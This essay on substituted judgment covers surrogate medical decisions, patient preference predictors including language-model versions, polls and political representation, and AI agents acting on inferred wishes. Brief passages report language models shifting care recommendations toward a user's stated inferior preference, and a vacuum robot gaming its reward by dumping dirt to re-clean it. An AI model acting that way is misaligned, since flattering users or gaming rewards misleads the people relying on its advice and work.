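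In his 2017 article *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, the philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two things that people value under the name of autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation, which roughly means that a person's life fits her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent cannot give a person the final say, but it may show whether an act fits her commitments. Suppose a surgeon gives blood to an unconscious woman who has refused it on religious grounds all her life. She would have had no say whether or not she was given blood, but the transfusion adds something to her life that she would regard as deeply alien to it.

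This gives substituted judgment a defence based on autonomy, but if non-alienation is what matters, the surrogate is protecting something else the patient cares about rather than exercising her right to decide. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses Brudney's similar suggestion, that what matters is authenticity, as part of what is good for the patient. On that view, substituted judgment begins to merge with the best-interests rule.

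Broström and Johansson sketch some justifications for asking what a patient would have decided that don't depend on her autonomy. A surrogate who tries to do what is best for her can easily slip into doing what he would want for himself, and asking the question may correct for this. Asking may also be a way of honouring her. A family that chooses the hymn a dead man would have picked for his funeral is honouring him, not protecting his right to govern himself. Or the surrogate may be continuing a relationship, since people don't stop treating a friend as someone with a point of view when she loses consciousness.

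If the purpose is to honour the patient or stay loyal to her, the surrogate need not make the exact decision she would have made. It may be enough to try sincerely, on good evidence, and to avoid a decision she would never have made.

### Deciding by the patient's values

If it is so hard to reconstruct a patient's decision, surrogates could instead start from what she cared about. Phillips and Wendler (2015), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, keep the name "substituted judgment" but interpret it this way. On their endorsed life approach, the surrogate chooses the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the influence she wanted to have on other people's lives. The surrogate does not have to imagine the patient choosing or identify a particular decision. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* reports their view that even patients who never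 mentioned incapacity have probably given some sign of the life they valued.

But a patient's values can conflict. Suppose Phil's first grandchild is due in three weeks and his family would like him to be alive for the birth. His love of his family may count in favour of waiting, while his attachment to the life of the mind gives him no reason to wait. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* objects that the endorsed life approach does not tell his daughter how to choose between these values. It proposes that she weigh Phil's values herself by asking, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?"

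The proposal relies on the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between a person's valuational system, which produces judgments about what is worth doing, and her motivational system, which moves her to act. A person acts freely when the two agree. Phil still has values that others can know, but he has lost the ability to act on them, so his daughter acts on them for him. The paper admits that this does not strictly preserve his autonomy and calls the result "jointly autonomous".

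The proposal avoids the question of which Phil to imagine, but it makes the outcome depend on which relative the hospital calls. Suppose Phil has two daughters who understand his values equally well. The elder is decisive and would stop the respirator, but the younger has inherited his anxiety and could not bring herself to do it. Both would be following the rule, yet if the hospital called the younger, the anxiety that gives Phil panic attacks would again affect the decision.

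Another proposal, the fiduciary agency approach, treats the surrogate's discretion as unavoidable and explains what entitles her to it. She is the patient's agent because she has authority to represent his will. She is also a fiduciary, with a duty of loyalty to him, because he depends on how she uses that authority. On this view, she must sometimes depart from the words of a directive to represent the person who wrote it. Suppose the patient wrote "no ventilator" with a permanent coma in mind, and he now has pneumonia and would need a ventilator for three days. A good agent might accept it for him, much as the manager of DeMott's menagerie might buy a zebra. The approach fits best when the patient chose the surrogate, since otherwise her authority has to come from the law.

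### How often surrogates are right

Researchers have tested surrogates for decades, usually by describing a possible future illness to a patient and asking whether she would want a certain treatment. They then ask her surrogate to predict her answer and count how often the two agree. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed the studies published by then. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* reports that they found surrogates were wrong in nearly a third of cases. This is only modestly better than choosing between treatment and no treatment by coin toss, which would be wrong half the time.

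Johansson and Broström (2008), in *Turning failures into successes*, found that a significant number of these studies counted surrogates who said they were uncertain as having predicted that the patient would want treatment. The researchers justified this on the grounds that doctors provide treatment unless someone refuses it. But that default only determines what will happen to the patient, so it is no evidence of what the surrogate believes about her.

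An invented example shows how much the score can change when researchers count "I don't know" as a prediction. Suppose 80 of 100 surrogates make a prediction and 60 of them are right, so 75% of the predictions are correct. The other 20 say they don't know, but the researchers count them as predicting treatment. The score then depends on what those 20 patients want, even though the surrogates have done equally well in each case. It falls to 65% if only 5 of the patients want treatment and rises to 80% if all 20 do.

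Broström's deeper objection is that no study of this design could show that surrogates fail at substituted judgment. The studies record what a healthy person says on a questionnaire she would prefer in a hypothetical situation. Substituted judgment concerns the preference the patient would have if she were competent and facing the decision now, which nobody can observe. Broström also argues that the surrogate should imagine the patient as well informed and free from undue pressure, while people who fill in questionnaires may be neither. Surrogates might therefore be better at identifying the patient's considered decision than at predicting her answer to a researcher.

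A husband who does not know what his wife would say about life on a ventilator is unlikely to know what she would say after careful thought, though he might. The studies therefore give some reason to doubt that surrogates achieve substituted judgment, even though they do not measure exactly what it requires.

A surrogate who predicts correctly may still not act on the prediction. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) describes two experiments by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich on simple gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. In the first, participants learned how one of six algorithms had chosen in similar cases, then predicted its choices correctly 82% of the time. In the second, they learned how an earlier participant had chosen and predicted that person's choices correctly about 80% of the time. But when they had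 to choose for that person, their choices matched the person's own only 76% of the time.

Smith and Krajbich think that the participants' own preferences interfered. They tracked mouse movements and found that people often moved towards the option they wanted for themselves before correcting themselves. Participants also tended to choose what they thought the other person ought to do to earn the most points. The gap of about four percentage points comes from small bets between strangers, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in medical decisions. It does show that knowing what someone wants and choosing it for her are separate steps, and that a surrogate can fail at either.

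Other experiments suggest how this happens. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* covers three experiments on medical and financial choices. People's choices for others were related to their predictions but differed from them on average. People who took high risks for themselves seemed unwilling to take them for someone else. Turhan (2026), in *New publication in iScience*, reports evidence that people predict others' choices using their own way of deciding, except when the other person has a very strong attitude to risk. If so, Tom's own preferences may influence him both when he works out what Ines would want and when he decides whether to do it.

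### Predicting preferences by computer

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2010 that a computer could help predict what a patient would want. This was the original patient preference predictor, and it prompted Sharadin's worry about bare statistics. It would take its correlations from surveys in which people say how they would want to be treated in various conditions.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three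 predicted the participants' choices better than their partners did, and the best accuracy among the models was 70.6%.

As with Petra and Marek, though, the score does not show how much each person's own wish affects the outcome. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients would want resuscitation, and compare two invented rules that are each right 70% of the time:

| | Resuscitate everyone | Follow a predictor that is right about 70% of each group |
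|---|---|---|
| Patients who get what they want | 700 | 700 |
| Patients resuscitated against their wishes | 300 | 90 |
| Patients who wanted resuscitation but do not get it | 0 | 210 |
| Difference that a patient's wish makes to the chance of resuscitation | 0 | 0.4 |

The second rule responds to what each patient wants, but it would let 210 people die who wanted a chance to live. A hospital could reasonably prefer the first rule because that mistake is irreversible.

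Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version based on the individual in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would further train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The model would then estimate what she would say about the treatment in question. In their 2026 paper, they report that they are working on a detailed prototype but have not yet completed and tested one.

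So far, language models have been tested on related tasks. Earp and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to make a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 85% as often as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. If people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, for example, this score would mean that the model matched 68% of the original answers, not 85%. The questions were also not about life support, so the score cannot be compared directly with those of human surrogates.

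Earp and colleagues also cite a study by Nolan and colleagues in which language models produced medically reasonable recommendations from simulated clinical notes and profiles of patients' values. That is useful, but opposite recommendations can both be medically reasonable, and the surrogate needs to know which one this patient would have accepted.

A further test suggests a danger when relatives consult a language model themselves. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) used 112 cases about the care of older people in which either the patient or a caregiver could plausibly be asking. When the speaker was neutral, the models had switched their recommendation by the fifth turn of the conversation about 15% of the time. That rate rose to 45.3% for patients and 44.7% for caregivers when the speaker expressed a preference for an inferior option. A daughter who asks such a model what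 her father would want may therefore get her own opinion back, apparently backed by a neutral adviser.

### Whether a personalized predictor adds anything

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalized predictor is unnecessary if the patient's messages and records contain evidence of what she would want. Her relatives would do better to read that evidence themselves, because training a model on it removes the date, the setting and any sign that she was joking. Without such evidence the predictor is unhelpful, because it will still produce an answer but base it on patterns among other people. The answer may even sound like her, so that her relatives mistake a guess about people in general for a memory of her. Starke and Jox had raised a similar worry, that a model could fall back on the majority view in its original training data even if the patient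 held the opposite one.

Marchegiani would use AI to search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources. An example from Earp and colleagues seems to support this. They imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing a 1990 email in which a man named John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. They say his family should weigh the email against everything else they know about him. But then the evidence is the email, which the family could weigh without any prediction.

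The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered. A woman may never have written about ventilators, but she may have left hundreds of messages that hint at how she feels about dependence, pain and risk. No single message would settle what she wants, and her relatives might not be able to combine them all. A model might find a pattern they would miss, but experiments would have to show that it predicts patients' wishes better than people who have read the same messages.

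Earp and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments cannot check a prediction with a patient who stays unconscious. Researchers can instead ask competent people about imagined illnesses, as in the studies of human surrogates. But Earp and colleagues want the predictor to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen otherwise out of fear. If the man who fears needles tells the researchers that he would refuse an injection, they will count a recommendation to inject him as an error, even though the predictor did what its designers intended. Researchers therefore have to decide which patient to imagine before they can decide what counts as a correct answer.

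### A surrogate whom the patient chose

Suppose a predictor is more accurate than Tom, and Ines had signed a form naming him as her surrogate. Um (2022), in *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction*, argues that following the decision of a surrogate the patient designated respects her autonomy in a way that following a predictor cannot. A patient who designates a surrogate entrusts him with the decision. Um describes this as shared agency, in which his deciding is partly an exercise of her autonomy. A predictor could replace him if his whole role were to provide information about her, which is how people often think of surrogates. Um adds that trying to predict someone's hypothetical choice can itself be disrespectful to her.

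The argument extends to medicine what Ludwig says about power of attorney. If Ines wanted Tom to decide, her doctors carry out a decision she actually made when they listen to him. She might have wanted this even knowing he would sometimes guess wrong. Many people would rather have a husband or an old friend struggle with the question than have a stranger answer it correctly.

One reply that defenders of predictors can make is that the argument covers few patients. Wendler estimates that only about 20% of people have designated a surrogate, according to an article by Stacey Kusterbeck. For the rest, doctors go down a legal list of relatives. A sister chosen from that list may be a good person to ask, but Ines has not entrusted her with anything.

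Patients also appoint people for different reasons. If Ines chose Tom only because she thought he knew her best, she might well want him to defer to a more accurate predictor of her wishes. It would then be odd to ignore the predictor out of respect for her choice of Tom. Appointment forms usually do not record the patient's reason, so it would help to include a question about it.

The two can also work together. Tom could read the prediction, compare it with what he remembers and make up his own mind. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews in which nearly all the surrogates thought that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine whether and how to use a predictor. They pointed out that the responsibility was theirs. Leaving the choice to the surrogate would answer Um's objection when the patient appointed the surrogate, but it is harder to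 defend when she did not. If she had said she wanted the hospital to follow the computer's prediction, a relative she never chose would need a strong reason to refuse.

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020) go further in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI should take precedence over the family. Even without such a rule, an accurate predictor could put pressure on relatives. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might come to have a moral or legal obligation to follow it, and could then no longer decide by what they believe is best for the patient. Tom would still sign the form, but he would be afraid to disagree with the predictor, and Ines would lose the judgment she chose him for.

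Shared agency does not strictly require a human being either. While she is well, Ines could write, "if I cannot decide, do what the predictor recommends". She would then have authorized a procedure, as she might authorize Tom to accept any offer above a certain price. The doctors who followed it would be carrying out her instruction, even when the prediction was wrong. Um could correctly reply that she has not entrusted the matter to anyone who can care about her. That may be a good reason not to sign such an instruction, but the instruction would still be hers.

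### Accuracy and whose decision it was

Earp and colleagues (2024) describe one way to respect a patient's autonomy, which is simply to "get the right answer", and note that critics think how the answer is reached matters too. The dispute is easiest to judge if we suppose that a hospital has a predictor that is never wrong. Its patients always get the treatment they would have chosen, which is very good for them, and most people would probably want to be treated there. If different wishes would have led to different predictions, the patients also have the indirect control that Sen attributes to the unconscious patient.

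But the patients have not decided anything. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* makes this point about real predictors, whose outputs remain inferences however much they draw on a patient's own data. These inferences differ in kind from preferences that the patient has formed, thought about and authorized others to use later. More accurate predictions would make it less likely that anyone had cause to complain about this difference, but they would not remove it.

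People also make decisions that are out of character. A woman who has always wanted every possible treatment might sign a directive refusing a ventilator after watching her brother die on one. A predictor trained on forty years of her letters might predict that she would accept one. Even if that is what she would say on further reflection, she decided to refuse. If the hospital followed the predictor, it would overrule her in favour of a decision she never made.

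*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, notes that if autonomy means sovereignty, prediction by AI seems futile because it does not help the patient form and express her own decision. Prediction by a relative would then be futile for the same reason. The advantage of a surrogate like Tom comes from his appointment, and he would have it even if he knew Ines less well than her sister does.

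Accuracy can still show whether a surrogate is doing the job well. If Tom's predictions were no better than chance, or always matched what he would want for himself, Ines's doctors would have reason to give him more help or to question his decisions. Accuracy also matters to anyone who thinks, like Enoch, that a patient's treatment should fit her commitments. In BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), Annoni denies that delivering the right treatment is enough to respect a patient's autonomy, but accepts that using predictors could honour her identity and relieve her relatives of some of their burden.

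Some patients recover and can say what they think. Suppose Tom keeps the ventilator on, and a month later Ines wakes up and tells him that he did the right thing. Her approval resembles ratification, except that she can no longer refuse the month of treatment, whereas she could refuse to adopt the sale when he sold her flat without authority. Her approval is also imperfect evidence of what she wanted when he decided, because the illness may have changed her wishes. If he had switched the ventilator off and she had died, she could never have told him whether he was right.

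## Acting for the public on the evidence of polls

Unlike an unconscious patient, a town's residents can say what they want, but nobody can ask them about everything. A town council settles hundreds of matters between elections, and its members must often judge what residents would say from only a survey or their own impressions. Residents also disagree, so a councillor who is right about what "the town" wants is usually right only about what most residents want.

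According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin defined representing people as making them "present again". Political representatives do this by bringing citizens' opinions into policy-making and acting in response to what citizens want. The encyclopedia calls this definition inadequate as it stands. One reason to agree is that the definition does not specify whether representatives must consult people, resemble them or only predict correctly what they want.

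### Deputies and proxies

Pettit distinguishes two kinds of representative. Suppose a woman cannot attend a committee meeting and may send someone in her place. She could send a deputy, who finds out what she thinks about each item and votes accordingly. Or she could send someone whose outlook is so like hers that he need only vote as he thinks best. Pettit calls him a proxy, using the word more narrowly than lawyers do. The deputy's representation is responsive because his votes follow her opinions, while the proxy's is indicative because his opinions are a sign of hers. If she changes her mind on the morning of the meeting and sends a message, the deputy will change his vote, but the proxy will still vote according to his own opinion.

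Political scientists have drawn a similar distinction. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues describe two ways public opinion can shape policy, which Miller and Stokes set out in 1963. Voters can elect politicians who share their preferences and then act on their own views, or politicians can follow what they perceive the public wants. Politicians can also persuade the public to want what they already planned to do. In that case policy matches public opinion, but Walgrave and colleagues say it is not responsive to public opinion.

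Both the deputy and the proxy represent the woman, since she has arranged for the committee's vote to reflect her views. She can keep directing the deputy, but her influence over the proxy ends when she chooses him. A citizens' assembly picked by lot is like the proxy. Its members face no election, so they have no reason to seek anyone's favor. Pettit argues that the people still have a form of control over what such an assembly does, because they set it up expecting it to reflect their views and would otherwise have set it up differently.

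One objection is that the people's present opinions no longer make any difference once the assembly is sitting. If the people get their control by choosing the members, the members' likeness to them seems to add nothing. The woman could send a man who disagrees with her about everything and have just as much control over the committee. This objection seems right about control, and it helps to show the role of authorization. The proxy's likeness to the woman gives her a good reason to pick him, but he represents her because she picked him. Another member of the committee might vote exactly as she would on every item and still not be her representative.

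A politician who follows a poll responds to the answers of a thousand people and relies on those people being indicative of the population. But the respondents don't represent their neighbours as the proxy represents the woman, because their neighbours did not choose them and may not know they were polled.

### Acting on what voters will want

Politicians also guess what people are going to want. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) calls the traditional form of representation promissory, because candidates make promises at one election and voters expect them to keep their word. In anticipatory representation, politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next election. Walgrave and colleagues attribute a similar idea to Stimson and colleagues, who hold that rational politicians sense the public mood and adjust to it before voters can punish them.

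Suppose a councillor is deciding whether to close a shopping street to cars. A poll finds 60% of residents against it, but similar closures elsewhere became popular within a year, and the election is two years away. She votes for the closure. If it becomes popular here too, she will have acted against what residents wanted at the time but in line with what they wanted later.

The councillor's motive may be entirely selfish, like that of the chauffeur who learns his employer's favourite route for fear of dismissal. Voters can still have some control over her, since she would have voted differently if she had expected them to dislike the result. But they have this control only if they notice what she did and care enough to vote on it. Re-electing her is also a poor substitute for ratifying the closure. Ines can accept or refuse one sale, while a resident who dislikes the closure may still vote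 for the councillor because of her record on schools.

The councillor also has two years to change people's minds. She could publish honest figures on air quality and trade, or hide the complaints from shopkeepers. Either might produce the majority she predicted. Mansbridge notes that anticipatory representation does not meet the criteria of accountability that theorists developed for promises, and proposes instead to judge it by deliberative criteria that concern the whole political system. This seems sensible, because a correct prediction counts for little in the councillor's favour if she made it come true by deceiving people.

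### A ruler who follows every poll

Suppose a prince holds no elections but commissions an accurate poll on every question and always does what the majority wants. His subjects get the policies they prefer more reliably than the citizens of most democracies do.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny distinguishes between correspondence and influence. A decision corresponds to a person's choice if it is the decision she favours, and she influences it if her choice helps bring it about. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) applies the distinction to research by Benjamin Page and Martin Gilens, who found that most citizens' preferences have remarkably little influence on policy in the United States. Policy can still correspond to what most citizens want, but only when the "oligarchs" want the same thing. Page and Gilens conclude that the country is technically an oligarchy.

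Unlike these oligarchs, the prince would change the policy if most of his subjects changed their minds, because the next poll would show it. So the distinction between correspondence and influence does not by itself count against him.

Answering a dictator's polls is arguably a way of taking part in government. *The benevolent dictator* (2020) makes part of this argument on *Equality by Lot*, a blog about choosing political bodies by lottery. If the people judge whether a dictator is benevolent, they must at least form opinions about what he does, and they may share those opinions in conversation, referendums or polls. The post counts this as participation even if the dictator is a genius who can always anticipate what citizens want.

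The argument is stronger for polls than for mind-reading, because a respondent considers a question and gives an answer, which changes a number the prince will act on. Polls can also be fairer than elections in some respects. A good pollster looks for people who would never go to a polling station, and nobody can buy a second answer. Ohya, a philosopher of law, describes a common understanding that the basis for ruling lies in the voices of the people concerned, and that nations adopted elections as an alternative when they grew too large for citizens to rule directly. If elections are only a substitute for hearing everyone, a more accurate way of hearing people might seem an improvement.

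Each subject even has the same average weight in a poll as in a referendum. Let N be the number of subjects and n the number whom the pollster picks at random. A subject has a probability of n/N of being picked, and if she is, her answer makes up 1/n of the total. Her expected share is therefore

(n/N) × (1/n) = 1/N,

which is also the weight of one vote if everybody votes. In a town of 100,000 with a poll of 1,000 people, each resident has a one in a hundred chance of counting a hundred times as much as she would in a referendum.

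However, the other 99,000 residents have no influence on that week's decision. If one of them changes her mind, the poll stays the same. The decision matches her wishes if she is in the majority, but it does not depend on them. Her fair chance of being picked has some value, but a voter who casts a ballot actually takes part.

The respondents may also not know how their answers will be used. If the pollster tells them that the prince will do whatever the majority says, they are in effect voting on behalf of the town. If they think they are helping with market research, they have not authorized anyone to act, just as Ines had not when she told her sister on the phone that she hoped to sell.

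The prince also chooses the questions and can stop whenever he likes, as the oil-rich ruler in Pettit's example can. His subjects' preferences are therefore not decisive in Pettit's sense. The table compares him with three other rulers whose policies match what most people want.

| Ruler | Would the policy change if most people changed their minds? | Can the people replace the ruler? | Have the people given the ruler authority? |
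|---|---|---|---|
| A prince who happens to agree with his subjects | No | No | No |
| A prince who follows polls | Yes, while he chooses to follow them | No | No |
| An elected government that follows polls | Yes, and voters can punish it if it stops | Yes | Yes |
| An elected government that voters chose for its convictions | Perhaps not before the next election | Yes | Yes |

The last two governments have authority whether or not they read polls, while the prince is in the position of Tom without a mandate. He could ask in his next poll whether he should stay in power, and a yes would be better evidence that people accept him. The yes would come closer to authorization if everyone could answer, if they knew what their answers would settle, and if he had to leave after a no, but a poll with those features would be an election.

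In his later work, Kolodny defends democracy mainly as a way to avoid relations in which some people are inferior to others. Bistagnino (2025) reports in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* that Kolodny argues representative government can avoid such relations if citizens retain enough control over decisions. The prince's subjects may have equal influence over one another through his polls, but they are not his equals. Bistagnino questions whether Kolodny's model captures how dynamic and interactive representation is. The prince's polls have a similar limitation, since they give him answers but give nobody a way to argue with him or make him explain himself.

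### What happened when legislators saw a poll

Whether polls give people influence depends partly on whether elected politicians pay attention to them. This is hard to tell from voting records, because a legislator who votes as her district wants may have known its opinion, shared it or been lucky. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, separated these possibilities with an experiment. In the summer of 2008, the governor of New Mexico called a special session of the legislature to consider his spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals, then sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts.

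The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion than those who did not. Because the recipients were chosen at random, differences in the legislators' own convictions are unlikely to explain this. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they normally are, and can be if they have solid information.

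Legislators might have passed the results to colleagues in the other half. In 2014 Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment to allow for this and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. But a coding error had made all the legislators appear equally close in ideology. After correcting it, Coppock (2017), in *Information Spillovers*, found insufficient evidence that the information had spread. The corrected estimate of the indirect effect is −0.150, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.325 to 0.200, so the data are compatible with an effect in either direction or none. The corrected results no longer support the claim that the original study underestimated the effect, but they do not overturn its comparison between the two halves. Still, one state's vote on one set of proposals is a narrow basis for conclusions about legislatures in general.

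The experiment also separates authority from information. All the legislators had been elected, and the half who did not receive the survey results had the same legal authority to represent their districts as the half who did. Receiving the results changed how much legislators' votes depended on their constituents' opinions.

### How well politicians know what the public wants

The New Mexico legislators could learn from a survey only if they did not already know what their constituents thought. Other studies suggest that politicians often do not know this. Broockman and Skovron (2013) asked nearly 2,000 candidates for American state legislatures about opinion in their districts and compared their answers with estimates of actual opinion there. Actual opinion explained only a modest share of the differences between the candidates' perceptions. Conservative politicians overestimated their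 constituents' conservatism by over 20 percentage points on average, and liberal politicians typically overestimated it too.

With an error of that size, a politician who sincerely tries to follow the majority can vote against what it wants. If 40% of her district supports a conservative proposal and she thinks 60% does, she will vote for it, believing most of her constituents want it.

A larger study, *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017), examined how 3,765 politicians perceived public opinion on nine issues in 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error.

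American politics might be unusual, and guessing percentages is difficult for anyone. Walgrave and colleagues therefore studied 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and compared them with ordinary citizens. In interviews between March 2018 and September 2019, the politicians estimated how many people supported various policies. The researchers compared more than 10,000 estimates with surveys of the public. The politicians did better than random guessing but hardly better than citizens, and regularly misjudged which side the majority was on. They were about as inaccurate when they estimated the opinions of their own party's voters. The results were similar in all four countries, even though Switzerland holds frequent referendums that might have taught its politicians more about the public.

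Politicians may know more than such questions reveal. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, suspected that politicians think of the public as many groups and find it unnatural to sum them up in one number. They asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale, and also to draw how their constituents were spread along it. They randomized the order of the questions. To measure where constituents actually stood, they combined 94,073 survey responses with census data and election results.

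The averages that Dias and colleagues calculated from the drawings were much closer to the truth than the politicians' direct answers, and the tendency to overestimate constituents' conservatism fell by half. Some of the earlier errors may have come from how the question was asked. But right-leaning politicians still overestimated their constituents' conservatism in their drawings. The study also measured general ideology, so it does not establish how well politicians know opinion on a particular bill.

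The drawings also suggest the source of some of the mistakes. Politicians tended to begin with constituents whose views were close to their own, presumably because those people came to mind first. This partly offset left-leaning politicians' tendency to overestimate how conservative the public is, but made the same error worse among right-leaning politicians. A surrogate makes a similar mistake when he assumes that an unconscious relative wants what he would want, but a politician can more easily correct it by commissioning a poll.

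These findings make it hard to defend politicians who ignore polls because they "know their voters". But the findings do not show that a politician should consider only polls. Walgrave and colleagues point out that even a politician who means to vote against public opinion needs to know what it is, so she can explain herself.

### What a poll leaves out

Even an accurate poll records only what people say when someone asks them. They may never have thought about the question, and might answer differently after discussing it. Lafont argues that a democracy should respond to considered public opinion instead of citizens' "raw preferences", and opposes reforms that bypass public debate to reach better decisions faster. In Lafont's view, citizens can identify with the laws they live under only if they are committed to convincing one another that those laws are reasonable. A citizen who loses a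 vote after a debate has at least heard the other side's arguments, whereas all she learns from an unfavorable poll is that she is outnumbered.

One possible remedy is to pick a few hundred citizens by lot, let them hear experts and discuss the matter, and follow their conclusion. This gives the government more considered opinions than a poll would. But if the discussion changes the members' minds, their conclusion may no longer reflect what everyone else thinks. The government would then be acting on what the public would supposedly think if it had taken part, which resembles treating a patient according to what she would want if she had been to medical school. Lafont holds that a political community cannot progress faster by leaving its own citizens behind.

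Lafont's argument does not depend on citizens being well informed. Opponents of women's political rights once cited women's ignorance of public affairs as a reason to exclude them, although exclusion had helped cause that ignorance. Lafont thinks that writers who use voters' ignorance to argue for taking decisions away from them make the same mistake. The comparison is persuasive as a warning about that inference, but only experience can show whether public debate will improve people's judgment.

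Polls also tend to miss how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose a council wants to move a bus stop. Sixty per cent of residents slightly prefer the new site, but the other forty per cent include people who could not walk that far. A pollster can ask how strongly people feel, but answering "very strongly" takes no effort. In ordinary politics, people who care can attend the meeting, organize a petition or vote on that issue alone. This measure is also imperfect, since people with more free time can campaign more easily, but it gives the councillors information that a percentage does not.

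A prince who follows every poll faces a further difficulty. Suppose his subjects fall into three equal groups, and he can't cut taxes, keep all services and avoid new debt at the same time.

| | Cut taxes? | Keep all services? | Avoid new debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each subject's view is consistent, but majorities support all three demands, which cannot all be met. The prince has to disappoint a majority about something, and he cannot learn from these polls which demand to give up. Another poll on the three possible packages would not help, because each has the support of one third. When citizens or their representatives decide together, they can bargain, discover which demand matters least, or agree on a smaller tax cut that nobody had proposed. They may settle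 on something that none of them favored beforehand, and the prince could not have found such a result by measuring their opinions more carefully.

Some philosophers also think that taking part in collective decisions is valuable in itself. They think that helping to make her country's laws is good for a person in the way that directing her own life is. An accurate poll does not give her a part in making them, for the same reason that the parents in the earlier example were not content when the father's brother registered the name they were going to choose.

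### Language models as stand-ins for voters

Someone who accepts all this might still want polls to cover more questions than people have time to answer. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo explored one way to do this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). "Augmented democracy" is the idea that software could extend citizens' participation by predicting what they would choose. The researchers took the preferences that participants had expressed among 67 policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, trained language models on some of these choices, and tested whether the models could predict the rest.

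The models predicted individual choices correctly between 69% and 76% of the time. They did better than a rule that assumed people would always favour the proposals of the candidate closest to their own political orientation, so their accuracy didn't come from political orientation alone. The researchers also used a random sample of participants to estimate how all the participants would rank the proposals by popularity. Adding the models' predictions made this estimate more accurate, but only when the sample included less than about 30% to 40% of the participants.

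These were early models, and later ones may well predict better. But the study also found that the predictions were more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants, and this kind of unevenness matters more than the overall score suggests. In an invented example, suppose the public is evenly divided over a proposal, and a model is right about 80% of its supporters but only 70% of its opponents. It will predict support from

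0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55,

or 55% of the public. The model is right about three people in four, yet it turns a tie into a ten-point lead. Asking it about more people will not help, because it will make the same mistake about them. If a million citizens each asked a friend to guess their vote, many of the friends' mistakes would probably cancel out, but a million copies of one model may all lean the same way.

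The participants in the Brazilian study stated their preferences about policies, and the researchers used the answers only to find out what a model could predict. No participant had authorized a model to vote. A government that put the same predictions into effect would be treating the answers as permission to decide for the participants, which they never gave.

Jarrett and colleagues (2025) gave language models a more active part in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They considered groups of people trying to find a statement that all of them could accept, a process in which participants criticize draft statements as well as vote. They trained models to write what a particular participant would have written, and reported that a model could feasibly take a person's place in this way.

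Their definition of success is close to what Kolodny calls correspondence. A model represents someone well if the group's procedure reaches an equivalent outcome with the model in her place. This is a reasonable test for researchers who want to simulate a discussion, but as a definition of political representation it leaves out the question Pettit's committee raises, which is whether the absent member sent the substitute. It also leaves out how taking part in the discussion might have changed her mind and her view of her neighbours.

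British voters can already appoint another person to vote for them. If the law let a citizen appoint a model instead, its vote would be hers, just as a patient's instruction to follow a predictor would be her own. But her permission covers only her own vote. If most of her neighbours sent models to the public meeting, she could attend in person and find few people there to persuade.

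## AI agents that act on inferred wishes

A language model that stands in for a voter only has to predict her answers. A program with access to her email and credit card can act on what it predicts, and companies now offer such programs to the public. Suppose Ines lets one of them do her household shopping. It has three years of her order history, and when her coffee machine breaks, it orders the newer version of the same machine without asking her. She would have picked it herself. The program is in much the same position as Tom, except that its makers had to decide in advance how it should work out what she wants and when it should check with her.

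### Learning a goal that only the human knows

Engineers can try to specify a machine's goal exactly, but this is easy to get wrong. If they reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer instead observes someone's behaviour and infers goals that would explain it. This is the familiar inference from past choices to preferences, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

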